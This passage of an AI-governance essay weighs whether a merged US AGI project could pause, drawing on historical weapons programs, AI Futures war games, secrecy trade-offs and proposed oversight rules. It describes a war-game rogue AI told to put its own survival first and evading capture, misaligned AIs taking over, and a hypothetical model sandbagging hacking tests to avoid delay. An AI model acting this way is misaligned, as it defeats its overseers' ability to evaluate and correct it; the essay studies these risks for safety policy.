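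In 1971, Nixon also announced that part of the program's main laboratory, at Fort Detrick in Maryland, would become a cancer research center. A merged AI project could similarly move researchers and chips to alignment. But in 1975, Senate investigators revealed that the CIA had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin despite Nixon's order.

The Apollo program ended early for different reasons. NASA canceled three planned Moon landings in 1970, the year after Apollo 11 landed, even though about 400,000 people had worked on Apollo at its peak and NASA had already bought rockets for more missions. Congress had been cutting NASA's budget for several years, and the United States had already beaten the Soviet Union to the Moon. An AI project that stopped only after winning its race would stop too late, because it would already have built superintelligence.

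### What separated the cases

| Program | Rival | Military view | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manhattan Project, 1944–45 | Germany had no bomb; Japan was still fighting | Wanted the bomb | Continued |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–50 | Soviets could probably build one | Wanted the bomb | Expanded |
| Biological weapons, 1969 | Soviets probably had a program, but nuclear weapons deterred its use | Divided | Ended |
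| Apollo, 1970 | Soviets had lost the race | Little interest | Cut short |

In both cases where the government stopped, it thought it could safely let a rival continue. Having another deterrent was not enough by itself, since Truman's scientific advisers argued that atomic bombs were a sufficient deterrent and the Joint Chiefs disagreed. It also mattered how much the military wanted the weapon. Nixon had founded neither of the programs that shrank under him, so he could cut them without admitting a mistake, although Truman hadn't founded the Manhattan Project either.

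A race to superintelligence looks most like the hydrogen bomb case. The rival is close, the military would want the result, and many people expect it to be decisive. But like biological weapons, superintelligence could harm the country that built it. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a country has little reason to fear its own nuclear weapons, while AIs are more likely than not to turn on people under current conditions. Unlike Truman, a president who believed this would have a selfish reason to stop.

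Four cases are too few to estimate how often governments stop their own projects. Even if the cases were independent and chosen at random, two endings out of four would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from 7% to 93%, at the 95% confidence level. But they were not chosen at random, since all are famous programs from one country within 26 years, and they are not independent, since one grew out of another. None involved a temporary pause. A president might find a pause easier to order than a cancellation, because the project could restart, but would then face continuing pressure to restart it.

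### What happened in the war games

The AI Futures Project has run about 100 war games in which people act out decisions about advanced AI. Kokotajlo described them to 80,000 Hours. Most begin in the *AI 2027* scenario, or a version set a few years later, at a point when AI is a few months from automating AI research. The organizers ask players to do what they think their characters would realistically do. Players take six or seven turns, which usually cover about a year.

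*A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* is a participant's account of an afternoon simulation with about a dozen people. The roles included the US president, the president's chief of staff and one person representing everybody working on AI safety. The participant played a rogue AI, instructed to choose its own survival over humanity's good if it could not have both. The players also rolled dice, and one roll went badly for the humans.

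In most games, the leaders do not stop. But in quite a few, the United States and China agree on a drastic shutdown, often after a shocking incident such as an AI escaping from a data center. Kokotajlo said that by then it is usually too late. In about four games, governments switched off most of the world's data centers and planned a safer restart, while one or both countries secretly kept developing AI on a small number of smuggled chips. The rogue AI that had caused the shutdown was moving between laptops to avoid capture. The players ran out of time before seeing who won.

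In another game, AIs at several companies warned that they might be unable to align the next generation and recommended a pause. The players running the companies told them to go faster, saying that competitors would otherwise win. After a merger, the players could still have cited competition from China, though not from other American companies.

About 10 games started from an informal agreement between the United States and China to slow down. These went much better on average, though some still failed. In roughly two, the governments limited compute without seeing what developers did with it, and alignment research made little progress. After a few years a new administration removed the limits, and misaligned AIs took over. A new administration could also end a long American slowdown. A 10-month pause starting at a random point in the four-year election cycle would have about a 20% chance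 of including a presidential election, compared with about 70% for a 34-month slowdown.

The games are weak evidence about what real governments would do. They start a few months before AI research is automated, which leaves little time to stop early and makes late shutdowns more likely. The organizers used some of the games to write *AI 2027*, so the games' resemblance to that scenario doesn't independently support it. The person playing the AIs often decides whether they are aligned, which largely determines whether a late shutdown can still work. Players who order a shutdown don't lose an election, a contract or a career. Kokotajlo also gave the results from memory, as rough counts.

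The standard games also begin with several American companies racing each other, so they do not show whether a merged project would stop sooner. The organizers could test this by running the same scenario many times, half with a merger and half without, and recording when the players first order a halt.

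## What secrecy would do to alignment research and outside scrutiny

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the government steps in only after a whistleblower leaks the alignment team's memo to a newspaper. In a classified project, that leak could be a crime. Secrecy would therefore limit who learned of a reason to stop. It would also weaken the safety research, because researchers find mistakes partly by showing their work to people who disagree with them.

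### Three kinds of secret

A government project would drift toward classification even if nobody planned it. Aschenbrenner wants such a project largely because he thinks only the government can keep spies out. Officials also have a reason to classify too much, since they may lose their careers for releasing something harmful but rarely suffer for excessive secrecy. Under the Atomic Energy Act, which offers a legal model, the government treats information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen came up with it. Apollo was mostly open, but a Saturn V rocket couldn't be copied by downloading files, as an AI model can.

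The project would have three kinds of information to protect, and leaks and secrecy have different costs for each.

| Information | What a rival gains from a leak | What secrecy costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model weights | A working copy of the model | Outsiders can't experiment on the model freely |
| Methods that raise capability | The ability to train similar models and their successors | Outsiders can't tell how the developers built the model |
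| Evidence about safety | Usually little | Nobody outside can dispute a claim that the model is safe |

A project could keep its weights secret and still publish which tests it ran, how the model behaved and whether its own researchers disagreed about the results. Nobody could rebuild the model from that information. The methods that make a model capable are harder to separate from safety evidence, because making a good case that a model is safe often requires explaining how its developers trained it.

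### What theft would do to a pause

The case for secrecy is strongest for the model weights, because their theft could wipe out the lead that a pause depends on. China could use thousands of copies of a stolen model to help develop the next one, and could improve the stolen model more easily if it also had the project's methods.

Model weights take up terabytes, so guards can search people for drives and engineers can limit how fast data leaves the building. Neither measure stops a researcher from leaving with a method in their head.

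In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, Hadshar and Davidson consider whether a merger would make theft harder. A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, and perhaps fewer models to guard. It could use the government's best security and spend more on protection than any one lab. But some weaknesses grow with the number of people and buildings, so a project bigger than all the labs it replaced could be easier to break into. The government could instead provide or require strong security at several separate labs, and new technology might make such security cheap enough for all of them.

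A single national project would also be a more tempting target, so China might attack it with more resources and start earlier, before its defenses were ready. Hadshar and Davidson don't know whether this would outweigh the project's stronger security.

Merging the labs would leave fewer targets but could attract stronger attacks, and these effects could cancel out. Suppose, as a made-up example, that three labs with similar models each have a 20% chance of having their weights stolen in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 49%. A merged project with a 20% chance would be much safer. But if the merger attracted attacks strong enough to raise that chance to 49%, theft would be as likely as before, and a successful thief might get the methods of all three labs at once.

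Hadshar and Davidson are more confident that a merger would keep model weights from less capable thieves. That would reduce the danger of misuse but do little to support a slowdown, which depends on the US lead over China.

### Fewer people to check the work

Suppose a project's argument that its new model is safe contains a mistake, and any one qualified reader has a 2% chance of noticing it. Thirty reviewers with security clearances would together have a 45% chance of catching it, while three hundred outside readers would have a more than 99% chance. Both figures assume that the readers think independently. Colleagues who share a manager and a deadline probably don't, so the cleared group's chance might be well below 45%.

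Security clearances would also shrink the pool of people who could do the research. Foreign citizens normally can't get a clearance, and many of the labs' researchers come from abroad. Other researchers would refuse to let the government decide what they could publish. Waiting for clearances could also take up most of the pause. The outside researchers who investigate Agent-4 in *AI 2027* start quickly, but background checks for the highest clearances often take months.

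Secrecy would also make it harder for China to verify that the pause was real. Inspections could solve this, but Astral Codex Ten estimates that the equipment the two countries would need to monitor each other's data centers would take one or two years to get ready. If the project classified everything and offered inspections only after using up a ten-month lead, it would have started too late.

The government might divide the project into compartments, so that people knew only about their own part of the work. This would limit what one spy could steal, but a worried researcher could also warn fewer people.

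### The Manhattan Project's compartments

General Groves wanted people on the Manhattan Project to know only what their jobs required. Most of the roughly 125,000 people who worked on it at its peak did not know they were helping to build a bomb. This rule hid a serious danger at the plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that enriched the uranium.

Richard Feynman, then a young physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, later described how his colleague Emilio Segrè visited Oak Ridge and saw workers moving large containers of uranium dissolved in water. They planned to handle enriched uranium the same way. The Army's officers knew roughly how much enriched uranium a bomb needed, and had concluded that the plant was safe because it would never hold that much. But they did not know that water slows neutrons, and that slow neutrons can sustain a chain reaction in far less uranium than a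 bomb needs. Such a reaction could have killed the workers with a burst of radiation.

Scientists at Los Alamos understood the danger at the uranium plant, but the plant's staff, who were exposed to it, weren't supposed to know what the uranium was for. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, sent Feynman to explain. When the Army hesitated to let him tell the staff how neutrons behaved, Feynman replied, on Oppenheimer's instructions, that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless he told them. The officer in charge thought about it for five minutes and agreed.

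An AI project could easily repeat this. One team might discover that a certain kind of training teaches models to hide their goals while a team in another compartment is using that training every day. The second team would hear about it only if someone with access to both compartments noticed the connection.

Compartmentalization also slowed the work. At Los Alamos, Feynman took over a group of technicians who ran calculating machines without knowing what the calculations were for. They had finished three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission to tell them, they finished nine in three months. Feynman credited the explanation, though some of the speedup must have come from a better way of running several problems at once.

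Oppenheimer persuaded Groves to relax compartmentalization inside Los Alamos, where scientists discussed the whole design at a regular colloquium. A merged AI project could also combine tight security around the whole project with free discussion inside. But this arrangement lets each spy learn more. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb, and the Soviets tested a close copy in 1949. Vetting had not stopped him, because the British had vouched for him. Army security officers did want to refuse Oppenheimer a clearance, but Groves overruled them.

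The Manhattan Project's secrecy kept information from Americans more effectively than from the Soviet Union. Fuchs was passing secrets to Moscow by early 1944, but Harry Truman got a full briefing on the bomb only after he became president in April 1945. After Japan surrendered, Szilard asked to publish his petition, and the Army classified it, although it contained nothing about how to build a bomb.

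### Making the research public

*AI 2040* recommends almost the opposite of secrecy. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he wants developers to "basically publish everything" about how they train models and what happens in their research data centers. Customers' conversations would stay private, and the model weights would stay secured.

In the detailed version of the plan, research happens in data centers separate from those that serve customers. The weights and some of the training data go into a database that no person can read directly. Code, prompts and the models' written reasoning go into another database, and anyone can request material from it. Members of the public can buy computing time in these data centers and experiment on the newest models with the same access as the developers' researchers. The connection to the outside carries about one megabyte per second, and a public archive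 keeps a copy of everything that leaves.

Astral Codex Ten expects the slow connection to make smuggling out a model's weights take decades. At one megabyte per second, only enormous files would take that long. A thief using the whole connection could copy a five-terabyte model in about two months. The public archive might protect the weights better, since a thief would have to hide them in traffic that anyone could inspect.

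Alignment researchers at universities and nonprofits could then study the newest models instead of older ones. Outsiders could also check whether a company or government had secretly trained a model to favor its own interests. China could see for itself whether an American project had paused.

Kokotajlo's group made rough guesses about how much research would leak to secret projects under this plan and two more restrictive ones.

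| Arrangement | Share of new methods that leaks | Who can check safety claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public research | 67% | Anyone |
| Guarded sites that release edited reports | 47% | Auditors inside; the public sees only the reports |
| Sealed sites that researchers can't leave or contact the outside from | 14% | Only people inside |

Of the sites the forecasters considered, a classified American project would probably most resemble the guarded ones, since its researchers would go home at night, though it might release fewer reports. By the forecasters' guesses, it would keep only another fifth of its methods secret compared with publishing everything, and would lose nearly everyone who could check its work. The forecasters acknowledge that they are not security experts, so their figures are weak evidence. But methods would plausibly leak from any site whose staff could leave.

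The most persistent critic in the replies to the AI Futures Project's launch post thought publishing research would speed up the work that a slowdown was supposed to hold back. Google published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI and Anthropic built their models on it. If somebody published a method efficient enough to create superintelligence on modest hardware, limits on giant data centers would no longer help. The critic would allow only researchers with clearances to learn advanced methods and would make spreading them a serious crime. The United States and China would each keep officials in the other's labs at all times, so that neither mistook the secrecy for an attempt to get ahead.

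Another reader worried that newly published methods could make existing open-weight models dangerous. Nobody could recall those models, because people all over the world already have copies.

A commenter who apparently co-wrote the scenario answered that restrictions would have some benefits but would probably make the public worse at judging AI risks and safety claims. Someone else pointed out that if only two governments could see a very efficient method, each could run it without the other knowing, and the deal between them might not last.

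The group had also hoped that publication would slow research, because a company gains less from a discovery it has to share. But whoever makes the discovery can still use it first, and publishing is attractive to researchers who want recognition. According to another commenter, a member of the group has since conceded on a podcast that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation.

The plan would suit a merged American project much less well than it suits *AI 2040*, where China has agreed to open its research too. A project acting alone would be giving its methods to China, and it could afford to pause only because China was behind. It could still publish its safety evidence, and it could hold back its methods until it reached a deal with China, since it could not withdraw them once they were published.

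### How open the labs are now

Private labs also keep secrets, so a classified project should be compared with the labs as they are. Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), from the evaluation company Apollo Research, argues that such tests could not have caught problems that arise much earlier in development, like the one behind the Hugging Face breach.

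OpenAI asked METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate that breach, and METR published a detailed report in late August. About a month later, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's own investigation of the breach, and that Korbak was METR's technical contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager on the safety team.

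OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, including clear violations of its rules for handling information. It did not connect the dismissals to METR or to the breach. Chan (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the company called the matter a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

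Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, which they published in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They wrote that they had followed the company's norms, and that OpenAI was still developing its rules for the investigation while Korbak was working with METR. Korbak said separately that OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable, and believes OpenAI put its near-term interests ahead of safety. Wang said OpenAI's reason was her access to an executive's email. OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked the company to remove it.

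Outsiders can't tell who is right. If OpenAI's account is accurate, it dismissed people who mishandled confidential information, as many employers would, and it may have good legal reasons not to discuss the details. But its silence left other employees to guess which contacts with outsiders might get them fired. Korbak and coauthors wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

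Their case also shows how hard it is to separate evidence about safety from methods that raise capability. A news article in September described concerns that OpenAI's Astra model was harder to monitor, and the three denied leaking them. Outside safety researchers need to know if a model's reasoning is becoming unreadable, but the same fact may give competitors a clue about how OpenAI built the model.

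Six weeks later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four outside evaluators, including METR. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one of these agreements. Six Apollo employees will work inside OpenAI for four months, with limits on what they can see, and Apollo can tell the public what those limits are. Altman had promised in September that evaluators would have the same level of access as employees, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that the pilot fell short of the promise but was glad that OpenAI was doing it at all without being forced to.

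In a classified project, METR might not have been able to publish its report, and the three researchers could have risked prosecution by publishing their letter. They would also have had no other American frontier lab to join. But a merger would have made some of their work easier. Balesni had to remove sensitive details from documents before sharing them outside OpenAI, while researchers in a merged project could compare the originals if they worked in the same compartment.

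### The unpublished testing framework

The government has already been more secretive than necessary about its voluntary review of new AI models. The White House finished the framework for these reviews in August 2026 but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to get it, as Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*.

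In September, the government handed over 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes the framework as "very partly" revealed. On October 30, the government told Protect Democracy that it was withholding all of another 30 records, which total 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that they include the seven-page framework itself. The government withheld the framework under exemptions for classified information, material protected by other laws, and internal deliberations. It did so despite a September agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

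Protect Democracy had asked for the framework's text, the terms for companies in a related information-sharing program, the names of the government's "trusted partners" and the legal authority for the arrangement. None of this would normally help anyone build a more capable model. The government may have good reasons to hide particular test questions, since developers could train their models on the answers, but that doesn't seem to justify hiding its legal authority.

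This is one administration's handling of one program, and a court could still order the administration to release more. But companies have to know at least some of the framework's terms to take part in the reviews. A merged project would have no outside companies that needed to know its rules, so its own staff and the officials above them might be the only people who could tell whether the project had broken those rules.

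## What rules would let a project pause

Supporters of a merger can reply that these problems come from bad design. A project would probably race if it had no way to stop, but good rules might let it slow down when it needed to. Hastings-Woodhouse has written a detailed set of such rules for a centralized AGI project.

The rules draw on semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. Hastings-Woodhouse does not report how many experts took part or where they disagreed. The case for the rules therefore rests on the arguments given for them and on precedents, mostly from nuclear safety, aviation and manufacturing.

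Hastings-Woodhouse says the project should have four priorities but lists only three: to keep assessing how hard alignment is, to stay able to give up on building AGI quickly, and to plan from the start for what happens after AGI. Alignment would look hard if, for example, models kept deceiving their developers after every attempted fix, and easier if the fixes kept working as models grew. The plan for after AGI would have to use America's advantage without violence and preserve other countries' sovereignty. If that proved impossible, the project should turn to diplomacy.

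The seven safety features are meant for a project whose leaders probably want to get AGI before China does. Hastings-Woodhouse discusses only some of the ways around these features, but leaders who wanted to keep going could probably find a way around each of them.

| Feature | What it requires | Failure it addresses | How leaders could evade it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Information escalation | Regular reports, emergency messages, a dissent process and whistleblower protection | Staff see a danger that leaders never hear about | Define the dangers that staff must report very narrowly |
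| Pause protocols | Danger thresholds, emergency stops and checkpoints | Work continues while people argue | Keep each training run just below the threshold |
| Board oversight | Technical experts with legal power to refuse a training run | Leaders approve their own plans | Appoint loyal members or dismiss independent ones |
| Audit and risk monitoring | One team that checks safety practices and another that estimates risk | Managers judge their own work | Accept only the most reassuring estimates |
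| Geopolitics division | Independent intelligence on rivals, and plans for crises | Leaders rush because they think a rival is closer than it is | Ask only for worst-case estimates |
| Verification project | Research on how to check compliance with a treaty | Countries reject a deal they cannot check | Start the research too late |
| Automated research plan | Limits on AI systems' authority and on how much they speed up research | Research moves too fast for people to supervise | Understate the speedup |

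The geopolitics division would be separate from the teams building AGI, because those teams could use exaggerated reports of Chinese progress to justify going faster. But Hastings-Woodhouse suggests putting the division in the Defense Department, which might also exaggerate if the armed forces wanted the project's models. The division's crisis plans would cover the theft of model weights, a foreign threat of war, an attempted coup inside the project, and an American pause. In a pause, the United States would tell China that it had stopped, share evidence of the danger if possible, and propose a treaty.

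That treaty would depend on the verification project's work. Hastings-Woodhouse cites an estimate that developing prototype chips that could enforce an agreement would take about 18 months, so this research would also have to start well before a pause. The work could take place outside the secret project, perhaps at one of the Energy Department's national laboratories, with foreign partners and looser security rules.

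The limits on automated research are meant to keep it from outpacing the people who review it. If AI made research 30 times faster, a project with 100 reviewers might need 3,000 to keep up. The Board would have to approve a maximum speedup that people could still supervise. The project would also need technical safeguards on the models, since a charter cannot restrain an AI that has escaped human control.

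### Who could stop the project, and who could restart it

Hastings-Woodhouse would make the project easy to stop and hard to restart. Any technical staff member who suspected an extreme and imminent danger could halt a training run by telling a designated senior colleague. Senior staff would take turns in this role. While on duty, they would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people.

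Whoever asked for the halt might then have an hour to send a justification to the audit and risk teams. If those teams found it credible, it would reach the Board and a senior official within several more hours. Toyota similarly lets any worker on the assembly line pull a cord to stop production.

A spy could abuse the power to halt work to delay the project. Requiring senior approval for any pause longer than an hour would limit the damage. In a more cautious version, junior staff could only request a halt, and the audit or risk team would have to consider the request quickly. That could be too slow if a model became dangerous within minutes, a possibility that Hastings-Woodhouse calls speculative but hard to rule out.

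The president could also order a halt without anyone else's approval, for instance during a diplomatic crisis. The data centers would have no outside connection, so the order would have to go through the same colleague on duty. If the project's director controlled that person's career, the order might not take effect quickly.

Only the Board could approve a restart. The technical team would first have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that continuing would be acceptably safe. The team would also have to present a new safety case at each of four checkpoints: before the first stage of training, after that stage, before the project used the model internally, and before it gave the model new permissions. A supermajority of the Board would have to agree each time.

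These rules could slow even a project founded to win. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks nobody can yet write a complete safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, so a project that obeyed the rules would probably have to pause. But the Board would have to decide how much risk to accept. American nuclear regulators expect a reactor design to have fewer than one large core meltdown every 10,000 years. AI has no comparable standard, and a Board under pressure could choose a lenient one.

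OpenAI's handling of its Astra model shows why it matters who can restart the work. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, August 7, 2026) reported that the company was pausing work on Astra because it "cannot rule out" critical hacking capabilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* called the evidence preliminary. So a threshold that OpenAI had written in advance led it to pause before it was certain, even though it had competitors.

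OpenAI released Astra about a month later (Fadilpašić, 2026, *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*). By then, testing had confirmed the concern. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Astra had found unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system, and had built working attacks on them. OpenAI had been strengthening its safeguards in the meantime, and they may have justified the release. But OpenAI itself decided when to continue, and it stood to profit from continuing. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's rules, a separate Board would have had to agree.

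### A Board the president can fire

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that Congress give the Board its authority by law. The Board would be modeled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at nuclear weapons sites. The president appoints up to five members to the safety board, subject to Senate confirmation, and no more than three can belong to one party. The safety board's recommendations are not binding, but the AI Board's decisions would be.

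The Supreme Court made such a Board much weaker in June 2026, when it ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president could dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission without giving a reason (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). According to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*, Congress can no longer protect members of multi-member agencies from such dismissals if the agencies exercise executive power. Refusing permission for a government training run would very likely count as exercising executive power.

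Clark, Cheuk and Farah (2026), in *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies*, report that Justice Sonia Sotomayor named the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in her dissent as one of the agencies likely to lose their independence. A Harvard specialist they interviewed pointed out that the ruling did not explicitly end the protections at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. The Court also let a Federal Reserve governor keep her job while her case continued, partly because of a long tradition of protecting central banking from politics, but an AI Board would have no similar tradition to cite.

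Congress could still make dismissals less useful. Suppose the Board had five seats and a restart needed four votes, however many seats were vacant. A president who fired two opponents would have only three votes left and would need the Senate to confirm replacements. The law would also have to forbid temporary appointments. A president with a cooperative Senate could replace the members anyway, but doing so would take time and attract attention.

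### What would trigger a review, and who would see the evidence

Technical teams would have to report on their models at regular intervals, perhaps every quarter, and whenever a model showed a capability on a fixed list. They would also have to report each time effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, grew by a set factor. As of 2025, according to Hastings-Woodhouse, OpenAI's rules used a factor of two, Anthropic's four and Google DeepMind's six. If effective compute grew tenfold in a year, a factor of two would trigger three reports and a factor of six would trigger one.

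A capability would trigger a report well before it was dangerous enough to trigger a pause. Urgent reports could go through a system like CRITIC, which carries warnings from American agencies to the president. CRITIC cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one in its first year.

Less urgent disagreements would go to a formal dissent process. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a three-person panel reviews an employee's technical objection. The panelists ideally come from outside the employee's chain of command, and the employee can appeal the result. Hastings-Woodhouse would let a representative argue the case so that the employee could stay anonymous. The project's panel would have to try to settle the dispute, whereas some agencies' dissent channels only let employees tell leaders that they disagree.

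Whistleblowers would need broader legal protection. Existing law protects government contractors' reports of "a substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but a researcher may be unable to show when or how an AI would cause harm. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. Congress would also have to state that the protection covers the dissent process, since nobody has tested in court whether it does.

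All these reports could remain inside the executive branch. Hastings-Woodhouse points to inspectors general, who investigate agencies from within and can demand their records. If the project were a defense contract, the Defense Department's inspector general could cover it in reports that go to Congress twice a year. Public versions without the secret parts appear within 60 days. But a report that arrives six months after a dispute would be of little use during a ten-month pause. Congress could require the project to notify committee members of both parties within a day of any halt or divided Board vote, and to include the dissenters' reasons.

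Independent testers could also see the evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists evaluations of the model by Apollo Research and the British government's AI Security Institute. A project could make a similar arrangement with an allied government, whose staff the president could not fire.

### How much compute to reserve for alignment

Hastings-Woodhouse asks the project to plan alignment research but does not propose reserving a share of compute for it. Without one, the alignment teams would have to compete for chips with the teams making models more capable, and the project's leaders would probably judge both by how much they contributed to the next model.

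A reserve could be 20% of compute in normal times. At the end of 2025, that share of the three largest labs' compute would have been about 900,000 H100 equivalents, roughly as much as OpenAI used for all its research and development that year.

A rule that reserves a share of compute for safety work would have to base that share on current compute. In 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to a team working on the alignment of superintelligence, and it disbanded the team the next year. Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, fourfold annual growth in its total compute would have reduced the team's share to 5% after one year and about 1% after two.

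The reserve should also grow automatically during a pause. If the Board stopped a training run, the run's chips could go to alignment research until the Board approved a restart. Leaders then couldn't argue that expensive chips were sitting idle, or quietly use them for other capability research. Auditors would still have to check that the researchers were working on alignment. Researchers using the reserve would also need access to the newest models, because experiments on old ones might miss the problem that caused the pause.

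### A disputed warning

Suppose a merged project has a ten-month lead over China. A safety researcher finds that a model in training does much worse on hacking tests when its instructions mention that a high score would delay its release. The model may be hiding its ability, but the project's director thinks the wording confuses it.

Under the rules, the researcher asks the colleague on duty for a halt, and the run stops within minutes. The risk team finds both explanations plausible. That evening, the Board hears from the researcher and the director, and three of its five members vote to restart. A restart requires four votes, so the run stays off. Its chips go to alignment researchers, who spend six weeks testing both explanations. Members of Congress learn about the vote the next morning.

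If the director was right, the project has lost six weeks, about a seventh of its lead, though the alignment teams had extra compute during that time. If the researcher was right, the Board learns that the model is deceptive before anyone has given it real work.

In a project without these rules, the researcher tells a manager, who tells the director. The director records the objection and lets the run continue. The researcher can't discuss it with colleagues in other compartments, and doesn't go to Congress because it would be hard to prove that the danger is specific. Three weeks later the model finishes training and starts helping with research, including the design of new safety tests. The project has saved six weeks if the director was right, but if the model is deceptive, it is now helping to design the tests meant to detect that.

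The rules would also cause false alarms. Seven six-week pauses would use up nearly the whole lead, and Board members might stop taking warnings seriously long before that. The project could prepare tests in advance so that most disputes could be settled in days. It would have to avoid punishing people whose warnings turned out to be wrong, or the next researcher might keep quiet.

### Merging only the first stage of training

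A partial merger could create a single project with the exclusive right to scale up pretraining, the first stage of training. The project would also assess whether its models could cause a catastrophe, and its only other permitted work would be training them further to help with AI research. More than five private companies would adapt the models, build products and compete for customers.

This would concentrate less power than a full merger, because the project could not sell services, charge monopoly prices or use its profits for lobbying. A pause would also do less harm. The companies could keep improving their products while the project stopped, so hospitals and businesses would lose nothing they already had. Several companies would know the models well enough to notice faults the project had missed.

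But a halt would stop only the first stage of training. Companies can make a model much more capable with further training, so dangerous abilities could keep growing during the pause. The Board would need power over the largest of those later training runs too. Withdrawing a model that turned out to be dangerous would also be hard if companies held copies of its weights. The project could avoid this by keeping the weights and letting companies use the models remotely, but that would give it more control over the companies.

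The project would also keep the AI systems that do AI research and could set off an intelligence explosion, so it would need the same rules for pausing as a full merger. Like Hammond's government data centers, it would put the most dangerous training in one place but would not ensure that anyone stopped it.

### Sharing the project with allies

The project could instead include other countries. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a public-private partnership between the United States, its democratic allies and the leading companies. It would start with a pilot project and add bigger data centers one generation at a time. If it went well, chip makers could sell their most advanced chips mainly or only to the partnership, and private frontier projects would gradually join it.

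Belfield expects the US government to make the decisions. Allies would probably receive information and exchange advice with the US, but they would have no vote. They could object, or leave and take their resources with them. Leaving is a serious threat because the Netherlands makes essential chip-making machines and Taiwan makes the most advanced chips. But a withdrawal would take effect slowly, since the project could keep using the chips it already had, and a frontier training run takes only months.

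Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes giving allies more formal power. The United States would have 52% of the votes, and eight other founding members would share 15%. The rest would go to other countries and investors, though companies could not vote. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two thirds of the votes and two thirds of the founding members.

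The draft treaty does not list starting or pausing a training run among the major decisions. The United States could therefore order a pause by itself, but its allies could not force one by outvoting it. The allies could still insist on strict conditions in the scaling policy, which sets out when the project may train more powerful models, because adopting that policy would take a two-thirds vote.

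An allied project could have a longer lead than an American one, since it would combine more money, researchers and chip suppliers. Forethought proposes using them for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. This would bring AGI sooner, which Forethought accepts in return for more control over when to stop and start. The plan fails if nobody orders the pause, as does an American merger that speeds up first.

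### Whether a powerful project would obey its charter

A charter is only useful if somebody can enforce it. A government can take over a company that is becoming too powerful, but Forethought's *AGI and World Government* points out that this check does not apply to a project the government runs itself. Leaders with superintelligence might be able to ignore the Board, Congress and the courts, so the rules would have to work before then, while the project still depended on other people for money, chips and labor.

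Congress could fund the project one year at a time, so that the money would run out unless Congress voted for more. Under the no-year funding that Harris and Harris propose, Congress would have to pass a law to take the money back, and the president could veto it. Overriding the veto would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Annual funding is a much stronger check, but it is slow. A project that broke its rules in November, a month after the fiscal year began, would still have 11 months of funding. It might also have money from private investors or from selling AI services.

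Congress would also have to know what it was paying for. According to Belfield, much of the Manhattan Project's money went through a secret account that even the Cabinet did not know about. Belfield's partnership would instead need a new funding decision for each generation of data centers, so there would be an opportunity to stop roughly every one or two years.

Divided custody of the compute would work faster. Under Forethought's plan, half the chips would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and every founding government could switch the data centers off. Each founding member would hold part of the encrypted model weights, and six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. Belfield describes chips that would start a large training run only after every party had approved it.

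Requiring approval is safer than relying on an off switch, because a project that wanted to break the rules could disable a switch on its own territory. But requiring approval would also let any one party block useful work, including alignment research, or demand something in return for its consent. A purely American version could divide the approvals among the Board, the data centers' operator and an official who answers to Congress, though the president might still be able to pressure two of the three.

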